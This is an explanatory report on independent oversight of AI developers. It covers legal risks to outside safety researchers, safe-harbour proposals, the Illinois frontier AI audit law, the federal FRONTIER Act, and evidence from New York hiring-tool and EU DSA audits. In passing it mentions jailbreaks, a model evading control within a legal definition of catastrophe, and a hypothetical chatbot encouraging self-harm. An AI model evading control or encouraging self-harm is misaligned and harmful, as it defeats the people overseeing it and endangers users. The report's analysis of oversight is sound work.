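Companies usually penalized researchers by suspending their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had done this during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing it most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The company gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts. A ban can also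 end a researcher's other projects that rely on the same model.

Lawsuits are a rarer but more serious threat. In the United States, a developer could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical protections on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues say it is unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on AI models. That uncertainty can itself deter a graduate student without a lawyer.

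These risks affect which problems researchers study as well as how many take part. Some choose harmless-looking attacks over dangerous ones, or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the testing has focused on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and attack on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues based these observations on informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred, so the real effect on participation may be larger.

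### The slow spread of safe harbours

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a two-part safe harbour as a remedy. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. In the technical part, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to reinstate accounts penalised by mistake. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, avoid damaging systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

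The most important condition is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher qualified. A researcher whose findings embarrass the company could not safely rely on such a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

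Criminals might claim to be researchers to gain the proposed protections. The legal protection handles this risk well because it depends on what people did, so anyone who misused a model or ignored the reporting rules would lose it. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder because a company sees only suspicious prompts when it decides whether to block someone. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to let others decide who gets access could offer a transparent appeals process, but an appeal may take weeks, which could ruin a time-sensitive study.

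Company promises also can't protect evaluators from criminal charges, which matters if testing an image generator means producing illegal pictures. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the computer fraud law, but safety research covers many flaws that aren't security holes.

Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the boundaries ambiguous. Other developers were slower, and in February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

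That year Longpre and other researchers proposed standard reports for AI flaws, company systems for receiving them, and a way to share flaws between developers, according to an MIT News summary of a report in Wired. Sharing matters because a trick that works on one model may work on others, yet some researchers tell only one company. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* explains that the report form borrows from software security so that companies can reproduce problems and decide which to fix first. The project has since produced FLARE-AI, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes as a working demo.

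In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). It builds on the company's 2022 safe harbour for ordinary software, which HackerOne says organisations have widely adopted. The AI version helps researchers only if the developer whose system they test signs up, and there is no good evidence that the major developers have. OpenAI's 2024 change remains the clearest case of a frontier developer widening its protections in response to the campaign.

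Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks professionally, so he has an interest in better terms for testers but is also well placed to know how companies respond to them.

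## Which laws require independent audits of frontier AI developers?

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. California and New York had already passed laws covering much the same companies, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the audit requirement. A bill in Congress would go much further than the Illinois law, but its sponsors are still arguing over the text.

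### The Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

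The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected. Google and Meta also easily meet the revenue test. A small lab with a high-revenue parent company would meet it too, because affiliates' revenue counts. But a lab that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would not need an audit, however powerful its models were.

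From 2028 each of these developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must also explain how the developer manages risks from models it uses internally.

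Once a year, an outside auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied. The audit mainly checks whether the company kept its own promises. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test each new model for help with biological weapons and hold back any model that scores above 80. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, recorded the score honestly and held back a model that scored 85. If 80 was a reckless threshold, the auditor doesn't have to say so, because the law requires developers to describe their thresholds but doesn't set any.

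A company with modest promises may therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious promises. The law limits this advantage a little. Developers must publish their frameworks, where critics can read them, and must justify any material change within 30 days. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. An auditor who finds material deviations must explain them and include any recommendations for improvement, but the audit provisions don't require the company to adopt the recommendations.

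### Who may audit, and who reads the result

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet the experience requirement by bringing in specialists. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, although nobody has yet settled what those are for frontier AI.

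Under the conflict-of-interest rule, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on it, disclose any conflicts of interest they have and explain how the auditor manages conflicts.

In an opinion article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski correctly object that the law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors, though as founders of an AI assurance company they would gain from a more formal profession. The law bans financial interests and doesn't mention research relationships, so they go too far when they claim it forbids those between specialist evaluators and developers. METR's past work with Anthropic or OpenAI, for example, wouldn't automatically disqualify it. A court or the Attorney General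 may eventually have to decide what counts as a financial interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

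The audit provisions give the auditor no say over redactions to the report. They also give the state no clear right to the full report, since officials who ask for access get a redacted version too. But the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so the evidence should still exist if there is a later investigation.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A fine of that size would matter to a company just above the revenue threshold, but hardly to one with tens of billions in revenue. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity from a failed audit.

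According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later. A company that crosses the threshold after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The law requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the first report, so the public may not see one until well into 2028 or later.

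### California and New York

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an annual audit, as Illinois's SB 315 does. Those two laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

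Disclosure rules can still show whether outside evaluators took part. In Illinois, for example, a large developer's report on each new frontier model must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Such a rule doesn't produce any audits, but it would make outside participation easier to count than it is from today's system cards.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models across the country. That is plausible for the duties the laws share. The Illinois audit also reaches beyond the state, because the auditor examines how a company runs its safety programme, and the company is unlikely to run a separate one for Illinois. Other states could benefit from the audit by reading the published report.

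### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this, and companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

Signing is optional, but the Code has legal effect because signatories can rely on it to show that they are complying with the AI Act. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

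The Code is therefore weaker than a mandate like Illinois's, but it may apply to companies that Illinois's law would not cover. Mistral, for example, had no named evaluator in public records in early 2026, and signing the Code gives it a reason to find one.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate duties. The first is an annual compliance audit, worded almost identically to Illinois's requirement, with the same rules on competence, financial interests and fees. The second, stricter duty would have federally licensed evaluators judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough.

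Both apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. The compliance audit covers those that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These thresholds would cover different companies from Illinois's. A lab with revenue of $20 million a year and $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company with revenue of $600 million a year and $500 million of AI spending would need an Illinois audit but not a federal one.

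The stricter duty would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. California's SB 813 uses the same term for auditors that hold its voluntary designation.

In the example of the threshold of 80, a licensed verifier would have to judge whether that number was low enough. The bill's test is whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given how likely and how large each is. This is much more useful than checking whether the company followed its own rules, but also much harder. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent teams could easily disagree. The bill leaves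 the methods to the verifiers, who must propose them when they apply for a licence, and to federal rules on minimum requirements.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility a strength because Congress would not have to write into law technical standards that might soon be out of date. However, developers could choose the verifier with the most forgiving methods. The licensing rules are the main protection against this, since the Under Secretary would have to find that each applicant has an adequate plan and is independent of the AI industry.

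The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. The process after each report has tight deadlines:

- The Under Secretary and the developer receive the report at the same time.
- The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended fixes.
- The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
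- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a response that includes the verifier's opinion.

In Illinois, an auditor gives its findings to the company and relies on it to publish them. Under the bill, a licensed verifier would send its findings directly to the government, which could also request the unredacted report and supporting material. The developer would still publish a redacted version, but officials could have the Under Secretary review redactions they thought excessive.

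The verifier would also have to act between reports. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to say so. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Developers that broke the audit or verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. A company that refused to hire a verifier for a year could owe up to $365 million. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations.

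Verifiers would lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless they had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This would give them a strong reason to report problems, but it could also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licences, which would make the reports harder to use.

The bill would largely remove the risk of ruinous lawsuits that deters some evaluators from voluntary work. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims, including claims of negligence, over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is where the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill doesn't extend this immunity to those who carry out the annual compliance audits.

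Compliance audits would become compulsory a year after the bill became law. The stricter duty would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client. If no suitable organisation applied or qualified, this duty would never begin.

### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce this one again.

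Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which helps Trahan, but the president, who prefers voluntary arrangements, would still have to sign the bill.

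Much of the disagreement is about state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the bill's targets. If Congress had passed that version in late 2026, it could have cancelled Illinois's audits before they began, with the federal replacement still at least a year away.

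In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to leave state laws alone until their replacements were ready. It also asked for clearer audit provisions. The provisions do need clarifying, because one clause requires developers to send officials a redacted copy of the compliance audit, while another requires them to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

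On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not yet been released. If her approach is adopted, Illinois's audits could continue alongside the federal ones. A large developer might then need a state compliance audit, a federal compliance audit and twice-yearly verification, although one auditor could probably do both compliance audits together.

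A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the job to government officials. Introduced by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, it would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His concern is reasonable where nuclear or biological secrets are involved, but weaker for questions such as whether a company follows its own safety rules, which an auditor can often answer without classified information.

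### What developers and critics want

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI replied that voluntary commitments should suffice at least for testing before release, tracing the origin of content, and "trust and safety". Business groups went further. The Business Roundtable wanted companies to assess themselves, and TechNet, a technology trade group, thought it was too early to require independent audits.

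NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises these replies and their main arguments. Opponents pointed to the lack of agreed standards and the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit. Supporters answered that companies have little reason to pay for a demanding audit unless a law or a customer requires one. NTIA accepted that audits cost money but favoured requiring independent evaluations where the risk justified it.

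Cost is a weak objection to audits of the companies that Illinois and the FRONTIER Act target. A $500,000 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.1 per cent of that revenue. The lack of standards is a more serious objection, and it remains after three years. Illinois avoided it by having auditors check companies against their own frameworks, which gives auditors definite criteria but lets developers choose how much to promise.

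OpenAI has since changed its position. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never backed such a federal mandate before and had not endorsed the whole bill. This is the demanding kind of audit, in which an outside organisation decides whether a company's safety measures are adequate. OpenAI's blueprint three months earlier had given the government a smaller role.

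The Hugging Face attack in July probably made it harder for OpenAI to defend self-regulation. OpenAI may also have had commercial motives, since the bill as it then stood would have replaced several state laws with one federal law. But according to the Malackowskis' article, OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed the Illinois law, so a wish to get rid of state audits can't be the whole explanation.

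Anthropic had been closer to this position from the start. NTIA lists it among the organisations that responded to the 2023 consultation by recommending mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities. By June 2026, Anthropic was calling for licensed evaluators.

Other parts of the industry remain wary. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is more concerned about conflicting state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said at a debate on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that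 Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless other tools back them up. Illinois's law is open to this criticism because it doesn't require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this criticism by linking a verifier's warning to the government's power to suspend a model.

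A paper that Bogen co-wrote in September also warns that large developers could capture their auditors or use costly rules as "regulatory moats" against smaller competitors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The revenue and spending thresholds reduce the danger to small companies, but they don't address another of her objections, that industry proposals focus on catastrophe and may miss harm to civil rights. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in many separate conversations would not meet either law's definition of catastrophic risk, because any resulting deaths would not come from a single incident.

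The table compares the Illinois audit with the two in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. It omits California and New York because they require no audit, and the EU's Code because companies can decline to sign it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law | Bill under revision | Bill under revision |
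| Developers covered (all with a model above 10²⁶ operations) | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer followed its framework and the related disclosure rules | Whether the developer followed its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
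| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who may audit | A competent third party; no financial interest on either side | A competent third party; no financial interest on either side | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Who sees the report | Public and state officials, with redactions | Public and officials, with redactions; the Under Secretary may get a full copy | Under Secretary in full; public with redactions |
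| Penalty | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | A year after enactment | Up to a year after the first verifier with capacity gets a licence |

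## How many companies and auditors took part where audits were already compulsory?

Two audit mandates have been in force long enough to produce a record, and neither concerns catastrophic risk. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, requires yearly audits of the largest platforms and search engines. These companies published their first reports in late 2024. Under both mandates, a private company hires an outside auditor, as large AI developers in Illinois must do from 2028.

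In Europe, nearly every service that owed a report published one. In New York, researchers found only 31 organisations with published audits after 16 months, and they couldn't work out how many should have published one.

### Hiring tools in New York

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Each year an independent auditor must compare the software's results across sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the software.

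The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men (40 per cent) and 45 of 150 women (30 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes the result can keep using a tool that scores 0.4.

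For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents in autumn 2023, as a job applicant would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

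About 5 per cent of the employers (18) had posted an audit report, and 3 per cent (13) had posted a notice to applicants. Eleven had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report. The sample leans towards employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, so the figures could be different for restaurants or warehouses.

### Why a missing report proves little

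The 95 per cent of employers for which no report was found did not necessarily all break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may use one that the law doesn't cover. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report on its website, or have decided not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

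Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's 2023 rules limit to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human decisions.

Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent, and the interview and CV 30 per cent each, needs an audit. An employer that gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 30 per cent doesn't need one, although the software may be just as biased. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

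Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law, which meant it did not need an audit.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reviewed the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and found that companies selling hiring tools had pressed for a narrower definition. Civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt, but it stayed in the rules.

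Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day for a single violation, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

The published results suggest that employers withhold some unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began searching, though it may have stopped using the tool.

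### What the published audits contain

In a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every Local Law 144 audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found more reports, 44 in all, posted by 31 organisations, some of which sold hiring tools. The reports contained 116 separate audits because many examined several tools or types of job.

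The search found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report that Gerchick and colleagues cite. The gap shows how few large employers the mandate visibly reached, but it doesn't measure lawbreaking, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

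Employers also didn't reliably renew their audits. For the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find only 13 successors from 2024. Some employers had posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, so the old report was lost unless somebody had saved it.

In this larger sample, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study's figure of nine out of 386 counted individual ratios rather than audits. If those nine low ratios were scattered at random among the study's 13 distinct reports, about half of the reports would contain at least one. Both results are compatible with a few groups faring badly in many audits. Neither can show how the unpublished audits turned out.

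A bigger problem for anyone trying to judge the tools is that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's success rate to men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, women's success rate would be 45/120, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If it advanced all 20, the ratio would be about 1.08.

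Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure would be 28 per cent.

Some audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and some employers' reports appeared to repeat results from the same analysis. Counting reports therefore overstates how many independent examinations took place. The rules also allow test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16 per cent of reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

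### The auditors who took the work

The mandate produced a small market for audits, although it could in principle have applied to thousands of employers. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 audit firms. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced 20 per cent of the visible reports and BABL AI produced 16 per cent, so these three firms accounted for more than half.

The number of auditors depends on who counts as one. Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, but others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. Two of those who prepared clients said this paid better than helping with an audit alone, and they refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. Others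 saw no conflict between auditing and advising. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor and called it independent.

The auditors' most practical difficulty was getting data. The law applies to employers, but the companies that sell the tools usually hold that data, and the city has no power over sellers based elsewhere. Auditors had to negotiate with the sellers, sometimes around non-disclosure agreements. One interviewee described the seller as the only adversary in the process.

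When data on applicants' ethnicity or gender was missing, some auditors guessed it from names, although the rules forbid this. One client with no gender data assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the American population. Another auditor said it would be easy to pick rows from a client's records that gave "stellar results", though they would not do so.

The rules left auditors a lot of discretion because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, they do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas, also found problems with the law's data requirements and choice of metrics. Eticas sells software for complying with the law, but Groves and colleagues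 heard similar complaints from its competitors.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. By September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This was to be expected, because applicants who get a rejection email have little reason to suspect that an unaudited algorithm was involved.

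The complaints system was also faulty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

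The department had also checked audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff faulted the department for not using its own enforcement workbook or asking the city's technology office for help. Potential problems aren't proven violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

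The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting told employers to expect stronger enforcement, which would also bring more business to audit firms like DCI. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since required a broader study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

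### The largest platforms in Europe

Under the DSA, the European Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large online platforms or search engines. Article 37 requires each one to undergo a yearly audit of its compliance with the act. The audited duties range from explaining content moderation decisions to assessing "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content.

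*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance". In financial auditing, that phrase means high but not absolute confidence. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires any opinion that isn't fully positive to come with recommended fixes and a timetable.

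The first round, in 2024, covered 19 services, all of which published their reports. Google had five of the services and Meta two, so at most 14 companies were involved. The second round, in 2025, covered 23 services, and all but Temu and the pornography site XNXX published their reports in late November or early December, a rate of 91 per cent, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

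Most services hired one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports this for the major platforms in the first round. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), EY audited Facebook and Instagram in that round, and KPMG audited TikTok. In the second round EY also audited Google, whose five services made up more than a fifth of the total. FTI Consulting and BDO worked for X, so at least four firms took part over the two rounds.

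The large consultancies had stayed out of the New York market when Groves and colleagues did their interviews. A hiring-tool audit requires some statistics on one piece of software, whereas a DSA audit covers dozens of legal duties at a global company. An 11-person algorithm-auditing start-up would struggle to produce a DSA audit report. First-round reports ran from 109 to 350 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes*.

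### Nearly everyone got a negative opinion

In the first round, every service except Wikipedia received a negative opinion (18 of 19). In the second, 19 services received a negative opinion, Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. If that count is complete, Wikipedia's opinion changed to negative in its second year.

A negative opinion is often less serious than it sounds. Compact's *From regulation to reality* explains that the label covers both adverse opinions, where the auditor finds that a service failed to comply overall, and qualified ones, where it complied apart from certain failings. The audit report for Google Play (2025) uses "negative – except for" to mean partial compliance, sometimes with the problem already fixed. A platform that breaks one rule can therefore get the same overall result as one that breaks many, and readers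 have to look at the opinions on individual duties to tell them apart.

Auditors found the most problems with content moderation in the second round. The act requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how they can contest the decision. On this duty, 43 per cent of reports gave a negative opinion and 19 per cent a positive one with comments, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2025). With 21 published reports, that is nine and four services. The most favourable results in the first round were for having a point of contact and a compliance function, which are much easier to check.

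Auditors could also issue a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion on a matter. KPMG's comparison of the first-round reports lists disclaimers alongside negative opinions and comments, so even a long published audit could leave some duties unjudged. By contrast, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was actively investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes this as a break from its peers.

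### What researchers doubted, and how Brussels used the reports

X responded to FTI's criticism by hiring BDO for the following year. Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks this raises doubts about how seriously the Commission takes the audits. He is right to worry, because an auditor that knows a client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. But BDO must have given X a negative overall opinion too, because only Stripchat and Snapchat avoided one in the second round.

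Auditors also checked the same duty in different ways. A researcher compared eight platforms on whether they let influencers disclose paid content, and all eight had passed. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that the auditors disagreed about what the duty meant and tested it with different degrees of rigour. A platform that passed with one auditor might therefore have failed with another.

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found serious difficulties in verifying what platforms disclose about their own conduct. Critics already doubted that the platforms' figures were reliable and complete. If an auditor can't check how many posts a platform removed, for example, the audit makes the platform's figure look official even though nobody has confirmed it.

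Deloitte's review of the first round found that the platforms had interpreted terms in the law differently, which is a partial defence of the auditors. Deloitte sells services to companies in this field, but the explanation is plausible for the first year of a complicated law. It is less convincing as an excuse for auditors testing the same duty more rigorously at one platform than at another.

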